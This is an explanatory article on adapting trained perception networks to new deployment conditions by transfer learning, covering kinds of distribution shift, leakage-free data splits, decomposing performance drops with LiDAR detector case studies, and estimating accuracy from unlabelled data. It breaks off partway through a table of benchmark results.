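# Adapting a trained perception network to new deployment conditions by transfer learning

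## What it means to adapt a trained network to new conditions

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images, radar returns or point clouds from LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses), into a description of the surroundings. An image classifier outputs a label, an object detector outputs boxes around cars and pedestrians, and a depth estimator outputs distances. Engineers train such a network on a fixed collection of examples and then install it in a vehicle, a robot or a roadside camera, where the data often look different from the training examples. The network then tends to make more errors.

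One way to adapt a network to new conditions is to collect a dataset as large as the original and retrain the network from scratch. Transfer learning usually takes less work. Engineers keep the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, and continue training from them with a much smaller sample of data from the new conditions.

### Training, and how to score the result

Training needs labelled examples, pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of a sensor reading and the correct answer. A network with weights $\theta$ computes an output $f_\theta(x_i)$, and a loss function $\ell$ expresses as a number how bad that output is. Training lowers the average over the $n$ examples, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

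$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The training program takes a small batch of examples, calculates whether to increase or decrease each weight to reduce the loss, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times.

For classification the usual loss is cross-entropy. If a network outputs the probability $p$ that an image contains a pedestrian, the loss is $-y\ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p)$, where $y = 1$ if the image contains one and $y = 0$ if it doesn't. Suppose three images contain a pedestrian and the network outputs 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for them, while a fourth contains none and gets 0.1. The losses are 0.11, 0.51, 1.61 and 0.11, and their average is 0.58, with most of it coming from the third image.

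Accuracy is the share of correct answers. With a cut-off of 0.5, the same network classifies three of the four images correctly, for an accuracy of 75%. Raising the output of 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the average loss to 0.41 without changing the accuracy. A later section discusses such disagreements between loss and metric. Training cannot optimize accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes it and so doesn't show which way to adjust them.

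A detector also has to put its box in the right place. Intersection over union (IoU) measures this as the area or volume shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area or volume they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pickup truck is 5 metres long, and the predicted box lies wholly inside it but is only 4 metres long, with a width and height that are each 10% too small. Seen from above, the IoU is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In three dimensions, it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65. A common rule for cars requires an IoU above 0.7, so this box counts as a correct detection when scored from above but not when scored in three dimensions.

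Average precision (AP) combines precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds. For example, a detector might predict five boxes for four real cars, and the boxes, from most to least confident, might be right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The detector never finds the fourth car, which contributes zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over several object classes. Benchmarks differ in how finely they sample recall levels, so AP figures are comparable only within one protocol.

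### Risk on the source and on the target

An average over a sample matters only for what it implies about data nobody has collected yet. Write $p_S$ for the source distribution, from which the training examples came, and $p_T$ for the target distribution, which the network meets in deployment. The risk on each is the expected loss over all the data that the distribution could produce:

$$R_S(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_S}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big], \qquad R_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_T}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

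*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) sets up the problem in the same way. It contributes to a line of theory that bounds $R_T$, which is what the network's user cares about, by $R_S$ plus a measure of the shift.

The loss on the training examples understates the network's loss on new examples, because training fitted the weights to the training examples. Engineers therefore hold some examples back and measure the network's loss on them. If the held-out examples come from the source, their average loss is a good estimate of $R_S$. For example, 900 right answers on 1,000 independent images give an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about one percentage point. This estimate applies to deployment only if we assume that $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the same. Ten thousand more held-out images from the source would make the estimate of $R_S$ more precise but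 add no information about $R_T$. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on scenes from a game engine. The detector did very well on test scenes from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had come to depend on it.

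*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows how large the gap can be. Wang and colleagues trained one design of LiDAR detector separately on several driving datasets. The copy trained on KITTI, which was recorded around Karlsruhe in clear daytime weather, reached a three-dimensional average precision (AP) of 82.5 on held-out KITTI scenes, counting unobstructed cars within 30 metres. On Waymo's data, from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco, it scored only 11.9. A copy trained on Waymo's data scored 85.3 there, so the American scenes were not harder in themselves. When boxes were judged only from above, the KITTI copy's score on Waymo's data rose to 45.2, compared with 90.1 for the Waymo copy. That pattern fits the main cause Wang and colleagues identified, which was car size. The best-selling vehicle in the United States was a truck about 5 metres long,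 while Germany's was a compact of about 4 metres.

### Three kinds of shift

We can factor the joint distribution of inputs and labels in two ways: $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Each standard kind of distribution shift changes one of the two factors in one of these products and keeps the other fixed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the right label for any given input, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Pedestrians look different in the dark, but the model should still label them as pedestrians. The direction of the shift also affects performance. In the experiments of *ACDC* (2021), a dataset of driving scenes in adverse conditions, networks trained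 on fog, rain or snow did much worse at night than the night-trained network did in those conditions.

Label shift means that the classes change in frequency, $p(y)$, while each class keeps its appearance, $p(x \mid y)$. Sanchez, Soum-Fontez and colleagues (2023), in *ParisLuco3D*, counted an average of 56.3 pedestrians per LiDAR scan in central Paris, against 0.6 in KITTI. KITTI's annotators covered only part of the field of view, which exaggerates the contrast, but nuScenes, an urban dataset with annotation all the way round, has only 5.7. Frequency affects what the best answer is. Suppose an upright shape is four times as likely to come from a pedestrian as from a post. Where posts outnumber pedestrians twenty to one, the odds on a pedestrian are 4 to 20, a probability of 17%. Where the two are equally common, the probability is 80%. A network that has absorbed the suburban frequencies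 will therefore miss people in the city even though each of them looks just as before. (In a real crowd people also hide one another, so the appearance shifts somewhat too.)

Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, meaning that the same input now calls for a different label. In road scenes, differences between annotation guides often cause it. Under the definitions of *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a LiDAR dataset, a person standing within arm's reach of a bicycle is a "bicyclist". *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) describes a rule that makes anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian. A cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot down is a bicyclist under the first rule and a pedestrian under the second, and a network learns whichever label it is trained on. Sanchez and colleagues found that bicycle lanes belong to the road in one major dataset and to the sidewalk in another. Terminology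 for these shifts varies between authors, and they call this one "label shift".

Moving a network to a new city or vehicle usually brings several of these changes at once, and the categories are not always distinct. Chen and Xia prove that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value when the target contains inputs that the source could never have produced. For example, daytime data do not determine how the daytime labelling rule would apply to a night image. Their definition avoids this problem by comparing the labels of neighbouring source and target inputs instead of identical ones.

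### The transfer-learning model

Transfer learning adapts a trained network by training it further on data from the new conditions. Let $\theta_0$ be the network's weights after training on $n$ source examples. Starting from $\theta_0$, the engineers lower the average loss on $m$ labelled examples from the target, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, in the hope that $R_T$ falls as well. The loss function can be the same as in the original training.

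Successful adaptation depends mostly on the starting weights, $\theta_0$. A modern network has millions of adjustable weights, and many settings of them would fit a few hundred images almost perfectly, most of which would do badly on the next image. Short steps from $\theta_0$ keep the network close to a setting that already works on the source. This approach assumes that good weights for the target lie nearby.

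In *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, Pan and Yang define transfer learning as using knowledge from a source domain and task to improve learning on a target where the domain, the task or both differ. They define a domain as the kind of input and its distribution, so moving from day to night driving changes the domain. A task is the set of labels and the rule that links inputs to them, which a new annotation guide would change.

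There is no guarantee that what a network learned under the old conditions will hold under the new ones. The textbook chapter gives an extreme case in which the images stay the same but every label flips, so that cats become dogs and dogs become cats. Without new labels, no method could distinguish this from no change at all, and the old network would be wrong every time. An adapted model therefore depends on assumptions about the world, which anyone planning an adaptation can partly check.

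Adaptation requires data from the target conditions. These data are easy to collect for a camera that is already installed, but hard to collect for a vehicle that is not yet on sale or for events too rare or too dangerous to stage. The target conditions must also remain stable long enough for the adapted network to be useful. Collection, labelling, training and testing may take months, and a network adapted to last winter's data is of limited use if the sensor has since changed. Slow drift is easier to handle. For cases such as the gradual wear of traffic-camera lenses, Dive into Deep Learning recommends continuing from the existing weights with a few update steps on new data.

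Finally, source and target must share structure that the network has captured. In one encouraging case, a simple correction for average car size raised the AP of Wang and colleagues' detector by as much as 41.4 points. The detector had evidently learned a good deal about finding cars but was drawing boxes of the wrong size. When source and target share little, training on the source can hurt performance on the target. Pan and Yang already treated this problem, called negative transfer, as an important open one.

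Transfer learning is older than deep learning. Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi published a paper on it in neural networks in 1976, in Croatian, which stayed little known for decades. *Reminder of the First Paper on Transfer Learning in Neural Networks, 1976* (Bozinovski, 2020) recounts the experiments that followed. In 1980–81 a network needed 395 trials, counting both teaching and testing, to learn the 26 letters of one computer terminal from scratch, but only 178 if it had first learned the letters of another. In an earlier experiment, prior training had slowed learning: a network learned A and B in two presentations from scratch, but needed eight after learning E and F. Pratt's *Discriminability-Based Transfer between Neural Networks*, from the early 1990s, described rescaling the old weights according to an estimate of their usefulness for the new problem. Pan and Yang's 2010 survey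 divided the field into inductive transfer (a new task, with some target labels), transductive transfer (the same task in a new domain, without target labels) and unsupervised transfer (no labels on either side). Adapting a detector to a new city with a few hundred labelled scenes fits none of the three neatly. In the 2010s, computer vision researchers routinely began with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and many starting networks are still first trained on a large general collection of that kind.

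### Which data, and for what purpose

In an adaptation project, "the data" can mean three different things. The source data are what the starting network was trained on, and the team adapting it may never have had access to them. The adaptation data are the new sample used to adapt the network. The deployment data are what the network will process in use, and they do not exist yet. If a team records its sample over two dry weeks in June, adaptation gives the network no examples of snow, however well it does on the June recordings.

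Hodge and colleagues distinguish between the world at large, the operational design domain (the conditions in which the developers claim the system is safe), and what the network has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the network may not learn it if it appears in too few training images. More adaptation data would help in that case. The network may also fail to learn a sign because the training settings were poorly chosen, which calls for better training. A Chinese sign lies outside the domain, so whether the detector needs to recognize it depends on where the car may drive.

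Labelled data from the new conditions serve three purposes, and each needs its own share. Engineers use training data to set the weights. They use validation data to make choices around training, such as which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training) to keep. They use acceptance data to decide whether the network goes into service, and should not use them for any earlier choice, because the checkpoint that scores best on a set of images tends to have a score that overstates its accuracy. For example, if 20 checkpoints all had a true accuracy of 90% and made independent errors on 1,000 images, the best of them would score nearly 92% on average, by luck alone. Real checkpoints from one training run make many of the same errors, so the inflation is smaller, but the best score is still too high on average.

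Practice and terminology are loose about keeping training and test data separate. Hodge and colleagues call for separate training and verification data and for independent testers, yet in their description of supervised detectors of unfamiliar inputs, the same set is used to tune the parameters and as the "unseen" test. Splitting LiDAR scans at random is also a problem, because it would put near-copies of the training examples into the acceptance set. A LiDAR may complete ten scans a second, and neighbouring scans are so alike that Sanchez and colleagues drew boxes on only one in ten. Splitting the data by whole drives or by location avoids this overlap.

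The training, validation and test data each have their own measure. The training loss, often cross-entropy plus a term for box position, must be one that the training program can lower step by step. The validation criterion is used to rank checkpoints and settings. It is often the same kind of loss computed on held-out data, but it can be any score. The acceptance metric, used on the test data, should reflect how the system will be used. For an emergency brake, it might be recall on pedestrians within stopping distance at a tolerable false-alarm rate, with the required value fixed before the test.

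## Sampling the new conditions and measuring the fall in performance

Before adapting a network, a team needs to know how much worse the network performs under the new conditions and how much of that drop adaptation could recover. To find out, the team needs labelled examples from those conditions. Some methods, covered in the next section, estimate accuracy without labels, but the team still has to check those estimates against labelled data.

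### Drawing the sample

Taking the same number of frames from each scenario keeps the longest recordings from dominating the sample, as they would if frames were chosen at random. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, drove a car with five cameras on campus, highway, residential and rural routes in fog, rain, snow, direct sunlight, low light and darkness. With ordinary daylight on campus, that made 25 scenarios. They reduced the video from ten frames a second to two and picked 30 frames per scenario, six from each camera, spread out in time where the recording was long enough. They preferred frames with at least one road user but kept a few empty ones, which are useful for catching false alarms.

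Equal shares give every condition its own score, including the rare ones. The plain average of those scores, however, does not describe deployment, where conditions are not equally common. If the network has accuracy $A_k$ in condition $k$, and that condition makes up a share $w_k$ of deployment, the expected accuracy is

$$A = \sum_k w_k A_k$$

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time in clear weather and 60% in fog. The plain average is 75%, but if fog makes up 5% of the driving, the expected accuracy is 88.5%. (Average precision does not split up this neatly, because it ranks the boxes from all conditions together. There the weights have to go on the frames before anyone computes the score.)

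An overall score can also hide poor performance on the part of the sample that matters most. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *E-Waste-Bench*, trained classifiers to recognize retired data-centre hardware in photographs. One classifier was right on 64.3% of the whole test set and 84.7% of the product-catalogue shots, but only 42.1% of the marketplace and auction photographs, which come closest to what a recycler would see. The test set contained only 178 of these marketplace and auction photographs. The labels were also uncertain, as two annotators agreed on an image's class 74% of the time, partly because the researchers had deliberately included disputed images. Having a second person label part of the sample takes little work and helps show how far to trust the score.

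### Splitting it

The sample should be split by whatever will be new in deployment. A camera fixed above one junction will record the same junction on other days, so its owners can split the data by date. A detector for a fleet of cars will operate on new streets and needs a split by place, while a system that monitors drivers' faces needs a split by person. In each case, all the data from one date, place or person goes either to training or to testing.

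Random splits can more than double a detector's score. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, examined a public set of 2,898 thermal images taken from drones. They inferred 39 continuous blocks of recording from the frame numbers, and all 39 had frames in both the published training set and the published test set. Their small detector found 32.7% of the people under the published split, but only 12.3% when they held out whole blocks. It also raised more false alarms with whole blocks held out, 0.18 per frame against 0.11, so the true gap was somewhat wider than the difference in recall. They call the comparison exploratory because they had chosen some of the detector's settings on frames from blocks that were later held out. They also did not check the inferred blocks against flight logs.

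A random split also inflated scores on footage of river litter. In *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), a detector's score fell from 0.672 mAP under a random split to 0.261 once the researchers removed the overlap in time between training and test images. A larger detector fell from 0.747 to 0.306. The rate of correct detections stayed at 100% for one class of litter but fell from 82% to 29% for another, so applying the same reduction to every class would not have corrected the inflated scores.

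Even when whole drives are kept together, training and test data can show the same streets, because cars return to them. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) tested networks that map the road from a car's sensor data. Separating the training and test data geographically lowered their scores on average by more than 35 points of mAP on the nuScenes dataset and by 12 on the Argoverse 2 dataset. The networks had apparently learned to recognize where they were and reproduce the map from training. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) passes on the advice to separate data by place, time and visual features.

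Leakage does not explain all of these falls, because a stricter split also makes the task harder by testing the network on places it has never seen. Lobandi and colleagues isolated the effect of duplicates by keeping their test set fixed and putting near-copies of 37% of its images back into the training data. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when measured against human labels, but by 3.0 points when measured against a model's labels. A network that memorizes a near-copy also memorizes the model's label for it, and repeating that label on the test image counts as correct even if the label is wrong. The effect may well be larger in video than in their product photographs, because neighbouring frames share objects, background and lighting.

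Routine comparison of file contents catches exact copies. In one release of HERIDAL, a set of aerial images for mountain rescue, Venkat and Anjali found that 66 of the 103 test images were identical to training images, and that the location codes used only in the test set referred to training locations under other names. To find near-copies, Lobandi and colleagues reduced each image to a 64-bit visual fingerprint and grouped images that differed from a central one by at most six bits. An earlier version of their method linked images in chains, each similar to the next, and merged 76,558 product shots on white backgrounds into a single group. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found copies both within and between datasets, so an adaptation team should also compare its test images with the source images, if those are available. The paper recommends deleting leaked images from the training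 set or, if that is impossible, from the test set.

Engineers make these mistakes in practice. One practitioner interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) described pooling images from several vehicles and splitting them at random, 70% for training and 30% for validation. Another blamed leakage on repeated re-splitting, which eventually leaves no image unused. One warning sign was a surprisingly high score in scenarios for which the team had little data.

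### Three numbers

The simplest way to measure the fall in performance is to compare the starting network's score on source data with its score on target data. This difference combines the effect of the changed conditions on the network with any extra difficulty of the target data itself. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, now known as ImageNetV2, by following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points on it. Their ranking stayed much the same, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

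*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring distribution shifts, makes the point with wheat. Detectors trained on European fields do worse on North American ones, but if wheat heads grow closer together there, even a detector trained in North America would struggle. A third measurement separates the two effects. Write $A_{SS}$ for the starting network's score on held-out source data, $A_{ST}$ for its score on the target, and $A_{TT}$ for the score on the target of a reference network trained on target data. Then

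$$A_{SS} - A_{ST} = \underbrace{(A_{SS} - A_{TT})}_{\text{intrinsic difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{TT} - A_{ST})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

Suppose a roadside camera network detects 92% of pedestrians in the dry inland city where it was trained, but 71% in a foggy harbour town. A network of the same design trained on harbour images detects 84%. Of the 21 points lost, 8 reflect the difficulty of the harbour and 13 reflect the shift from the training conditions. Adaptation might recover the 13. If the town requires 90%, the team should probably consider a better sensor or a stronger network, because more fine-tuning is unlikely to reach that figure.

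A poorly trained reference makes the new conditions look harder than they are. If the team had only 500 harbour images, and the reference reached 76% for lack of data, the same arithmetic would attribute 16 points to difficulty and only 5 to the shift. The reference is also not a strict upper limit, since a fine-tuned network has learned from both distributions and may beat it.

Because target data are scarce, WILDS replaces part of the source training set with target examples, keeping the total about the same, and tests on the target alone. On wheat-head detection, the network trained on this mixture scored 63.3, against 49.6 for the network that had seen no target data, giving an estimated loss of 13.7 points from the shift. The mixed network's score may be slightly low as a reference because the network has to fit both distributions. For Camelyon17, a hospital dataset in which a network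 looks for tumours in tissue images, WILDS could compare only source with target. Accuracy fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one, but these figures do not show how much harder the new hospital's slides were. Results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points, so a single run could have given quite a different answer.

The reference and the starting network should also share a design and a training recipe. Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2024), in *Align and Distill*, checked this for methods that adapt detectors without target labels. Earlier studies used stronger image augmentation and averaged weights for the adapted detectors but not for the detectors used for comparison. Adding both raised the unadapted detector by 7.2 points on a foggy version of the Cityscapes street scenes, with no foggy images in training, and the target-trained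 reference by 2.6. In fair comparisons, none of the earlier methods beat the target-trained reference. When adapting from video-game images to real streets, all of them did worse than no adaptation.

### Where the KITTI detector lost its points

Wang and colleagues published all three numbers for their LiDAR car detectors, so each fall in performance can be split into parts. The scores below are for 3D detection of unobstructed cars within 30 metres, using the detector trained on KITTI.

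| Target | KITTI detector on KITTI | KITTI detector on target | Target-trained reference | Intrinsic difficulty | Cost of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 82.5 | 11.9 | 85.3 | −2.8 | 73.4 |
| nuScenes | 82.5 | 13.3 | 38.1 | 44.4 | 24.8 |
| Argoverse | 82.5 | 27.7 | 57.8 | 24.7 | 30.1 |
| Lyft | 82.5 | 51.8 | 87.3 | −4.8 | 35.5 |

Performance falls by about 70 points on both Waymo and nuScenes, but the two falls need different responses. The whole loss on Waymo comes from the shift, while nearly two thirds of the loss on nuScenes remains even for a detector trained there. The nuScenes LiDAR has only 32 beams, and Waymo's data contain about ten times as many points per car. The nuScenes detector even scored higher on Waymo's scenes than on its own in bird's-eye view (78.8 against 73.4), which is consistent with the sensor being the limit. However, the four reference detectors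 were each trained on 11,000 to 13,000 scenes and the KITTI detector on 3,712, so some of the loss attributed to the shift may come from a shortage of training data.

Wang and colleagues based their finding about car size on two tests. First, they lowered the overlap (IoU) that a predicted box needs to count as correct. With the threshold below about 0.4, detectors trained on other datasets did as well on KITTI as those trained on KITTI, so they were finding the cars. Next, they gave each detected car its true dimensions without changing its position or heading. The KITTI-trained detector's score rose from 11.9 to 77.1 on Waymo, recovering 65 of the 73 points lost in the shift, and from 13.3 to 33.5 on nuScenes.

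That experiment used the correct answers, so it serves only as a diagnosis. The practical version needs only the average car size in the new country. Wang and colleagues resized the boxes and the laser points inside them in the German scenes to match that average, then fine-tuned on the altered scenes. This produced the 41-point gain on Waymo mentioned earlier. Adding the average difference in size to every predicted box was unreliable, and on Argoverse it cut the score from 27.7 to 9.0. The detector already enlarged its boxes somewhat for larger cars, so the correction overshot. Fine-tuning on ten labelled target scenes reached 70.9 on Waymo but only 21.7 on nuScenes, where resizing reached 23.9.

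### Car-trained detectors on a bicycle

*Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection* (Finkbeiner, Buettner and colleagues, 2026) tests four detectors of different designs, all trained on nuScenes, on recordings from a bicycle in Munich that carried two stacked LiDARs. A bicycle sits lower than a car, turns more sharply and travels among other cyclists.

An automatic pipeline produced the training labels without manual work. Several detectors, trained on Waymo, nuScenes and Lyft data, each proposed boxes in the bicycle recordings. The pipeline merged overlapping proposals and followed objects from frame to frame, so a consistent track counted for more than one odd detection. It was built on software that discards cyclists, but was modified to keep them. This gave 941 labelled training frames from 33 sequences. For the test, people corrected the automatic boxes against camera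 images in 86 frames from three other sequences, a total of 1,854 boxes.

The detectors originally distinguished ten classes, so the researchers replaced the output layers with new ones for three classes and fine-tuned each network for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They counted a prediction as correct if its centre lay within a set distance of the true centre, and averaged the scores over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. These scores are therefore not comparable with the IoU-based ones above.

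| Detector | mAP before → after | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 48.4 → 71.8 | 68.5 → 81.3 | 27.9 → 59.7 | 48.9 → 74.4 |
| SECOND-MH | 56.6 → 74.2 | 78.6 → 80.7 | 44.1 → 68.3 | 47.0 → 73.5 |
| TransFusion-L | 62.3 → 77.1 | 78.8 → 83.8 | 49.7 → 69.8 | 58.4 → 77.7 |
| VoxelNeXt | 63.5 → 77.2 | 79.3 → 83.5 | 51.8 → 70.5 | 59.5 → 77.7 |

Before fine-tuning, the detectors recognized vehicles reasonably well but people much less well. Some mistook poles and bushes for pedestrians, which Finkbeiner and colleagues attribute to the sensor's low position. They conclude that the change of platform mainly reduces performance on pedestrians and cyclists. The scores before fine-tuning don't establish this on their own, because these detectors may also struggle with pedestrians on nuScenes, and the study gives no nuScenes scores for comparison. The scores after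 fine-tuning are better evidence. Vehicle scores rose by 2 to 13 points, while pedestrian and cyclist scores rose by at least 18 points with every detector, so adaptation could repair at least that much of the weakness.

The fine-tuned detectors also scored higher than the labels they were trained on, which reached only 63.9 mAP against the human-checked boxes. This can happen when the errors in the labels are inconsistent. If the automatic labels miss a cyclist in one frame and catch a similar one in the next, the network has no consistent rule to learn from the misses. The metric probably contributes too, because average precision rewards a detector for adding uncertain boxes at the bottom of its ranking, and the labelling pipeline left such boxes out. The network would still learn a consistent error, such as always placing a cyclist's box too far back.

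At two frames a second, 86 frames amount to 43 seconds of riding. If a pedestrian typically stays in view for five seconds, the 396 pedestrian boxes come from about 40 people. The sequences are separate in time from the training data, but all the recordings were made around one university, and the paper reports no split by street or by day. The human checkers also started from the automatic boxes, so any small position errors they left in would favour networks trained on labels with the same errors.

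This test can support the finding that fine-tuning helped a great deal on these streets. A gain of 14 to 23 points is hard to attribute to luck in the choice of frames, although the four detectors share the same three sequences, so their results aren't independent. The test is too small to rank VoxelNeXt above TransFusion-L on a difference of 0.1, and it doesn't cover rain, darkness or another city. For a confidence interval, the sample size is three, because the unit is the sequence and not the frame (see the section on the acceptance test). For a decision about deployment, thirty sequences of three frames each would be far more informative than three sequences of about thirty frames, for the same labelling effort.

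### Labels from a foundation model

Gohari and colleagues took their automatic labels from a single large model, SAM3, which finds objects in an image from a text prompt such as "truck". SAM3 is too slow to run in a car, so they used it to label their unannotated driving frames and then fine-tuned YOLOv8, a fast standard detector, on those labels. On the 750 hand-labelled frames, YOLOv8's mAP rose from 34.2 to 50.2, still below SAM3's 56.1.

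The test is broader than the bicycle one, with 25 scenarios instead of three sequences, but it is less separate from the training data. The researchers kept the 750 test frames out of training, but both sets came from the same pool of frames half a second apart, so the network may have trained on near-copies of the test images. Human test labels limit the damage from memorized model errors, as the hardware photographs showed, but the river-litter results suggest that overlap in time can matter a lot in video. The 50.2 is best read as performance on these drives, since a foggy highway on another day could be harder.

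The scores for single scenarios are noisy because each rests on only 30 frames, with about four objects per frame. SAM3 scored higher on campus in fog (68.9) than in ordinary daylight (49.6), presumably because the foggy frames contained nearer or simpler objects. The largest reported gain, 32.7 points in direct sunlight on residential streets, also rests on 30 frames. Where unrelated models all do badly, the condition itself is probably hard. On dark highways, YOLOv8 scored 12.9, SAM3 26.8 and a third detector, Co-DETR, 25.6, which the researchers attribute to motion blur and lack of contrast. Such agreement between models is a rough substitute for a reference model trained on the target conditions when nobody can train one.

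The researchers also dropped every box with a confidence below 0.5 before scoring. A car detected in fog with a confidence of 0.4 therefore counts as missed, so fine-tuning could raise the score partly by making the network more confident about objects it already detected. Reporting results at a lower cut-off as well would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

Automatic labels are riskier in a test set than in a training set. When Lobandi and colleagues enlarged their training set, accuracy measured against human labels levelled off after about a quarter of the data, but accuracy measured against automatic labels kept rising because the classifiers were still getting better at imitating the model that produced those labels. A team that checked its progress only against automatic labels would have kept collecting data after it had stopped improving accuracy against human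 labels.

### Measurements without a reference

Studies in 2026 still often lack a target-trained reference, and neither the bicycle study nor the weather study has one. *Domain Adaptive Object Detection via Dual-Stream Bilevel-Cycle Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for adapting detectors without target labels, using four shifts. The method raised mAP on foggy Cityscapes from 35.1 to 64.7, and the score for cars from 34.4 to 62.2 when moving from KITTI to Cityscapes. The main results include no detector trained on the target's labels, so a reader can't tell how much room for improvement remains. Kay and colleagues' unadapted detector, which had a more modern design and broader pretraining, already scored 59.1 on foggy Cityscapes. Their test included lighter fog, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a better starting network might also have provided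 part of the 30-point gain.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Domain Shift in Peach Leaf Damage Classification*, Cánovas-Rodríguez, González-Illán and colleagues (2026) trained 14 networks to classify leaf damage, using 1,366 leaves from public photographs, and tested them in a commercial orchard in Spain. They measured macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. Twelve of the 14 networks did worse in the orchard, with a mean loss of 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on fewer than 150 orchard leaves, the best network reached 0.93.

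The orchard test contained 37 leaves. Only seven leaves in the whole orchard sample showed damage from chewing insects, so one or two of those were in the test, and that class makes up a quarter of the score. If there was only one, that leaf alone could change the score by up to 0.25, more than the average drop the study reports. The source scores also cover six kinds of damage, while the orchard scores cover four because two never appeared there. One of the missing two, mite damage, had been among the hardest. Scoring the same networks on the same four classes in both places would have given a cleaner comparison with no extra effort.

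The study's results are a reason to test networks in the target conditions before choosing one to start from. The best network on the public photographs fell from 0.85 to 0.55 in the orchard, while a smaller one stayed at 0.81. With only 37 leaves, this ranking could easily change, but it was not apparent from the public scores.

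## What unlabelled data can reveal and repair

A newly installed camera records thousands of frames before anyone labels one. A team can use these frames alone to estimate how well the starting network performs at the new site and to try several repairs, which often requires only computing time. Each technique relies on an assumption about how the target differs from the source, and unlabelled frames can only partly test that assumption.

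### Estimating accuracy without labels

A network's average confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy when conditions shift, because networks often assign high confidence to images they misclassify. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) found that average confidence differed from a classifier's true accuracy by an average of 24.6 percentage points on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs. Their alternative, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses confidence only to sort the images.

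Suppose a classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 held-out source images. The team sorts these images by confidence and finds the threshold $t$ that leaves 100 of them, the number of errors, below it. Say this is 0.72. The team then runs the classifier on the unlabelled target images. If 24% of them have a confidence below 0.72, the estimated accuracy is 76%. With $s(x)$ for the confidence on image $x$, the two steps are

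$$\Pr_{x\sim p_S}[s(x)<t] = \text{source error}, \qquad \text{estimated target error} = \Pr_{x\sim p_T}[s(x)<t]$$

Some images below the threshold are classified correctly, and some above it are classified incorrectly. The threshold is chosen so that these two groups are the same size on the source data, and the estimate is right if they are also the same size on the target data. With a classifier calibrated on source data, Garg and colleagues' estimates were off by 0.8 points on average on newly collected ImageNet test sets, but by 6.6 to 18.3 points when familiar classes contained kinds of animal or object absent from training.

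The team can also estimate the network's error on target images by training two copies on the same source data, with different random starting weights, and measuring the share of target images on which they disagree. This estimate misses images where both copies make the same mistake. When Garg and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on digits from other collections, including photographed house numbers, it was off by 24 percentage points on average.

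*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a version that uses many networks. For each pair, the team plots agreement on the source against agreement on the target, which needs no target labels. If the points fall on a line, the networks' source and target accuracies usually fall on nearly the same line. So if the line matches 90% agreement on the source with 74% on the target, a network with 90% source accuracy should score about 74% on the target. If the points do not form a line, the team knows not to use the method. The estimate can still be wrong when the points do form a line, because agreement can rise while the predictions are consistently wrong, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out.

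Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by estimated and by true performance, and counted a method as effective if the correlation between the two rankings exceeded 0.7. They concluded that the methods do well on synthetic corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. A selection of their results shows where the methods fail.

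| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | synthetic corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C | synthetic corruption | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | time and region | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
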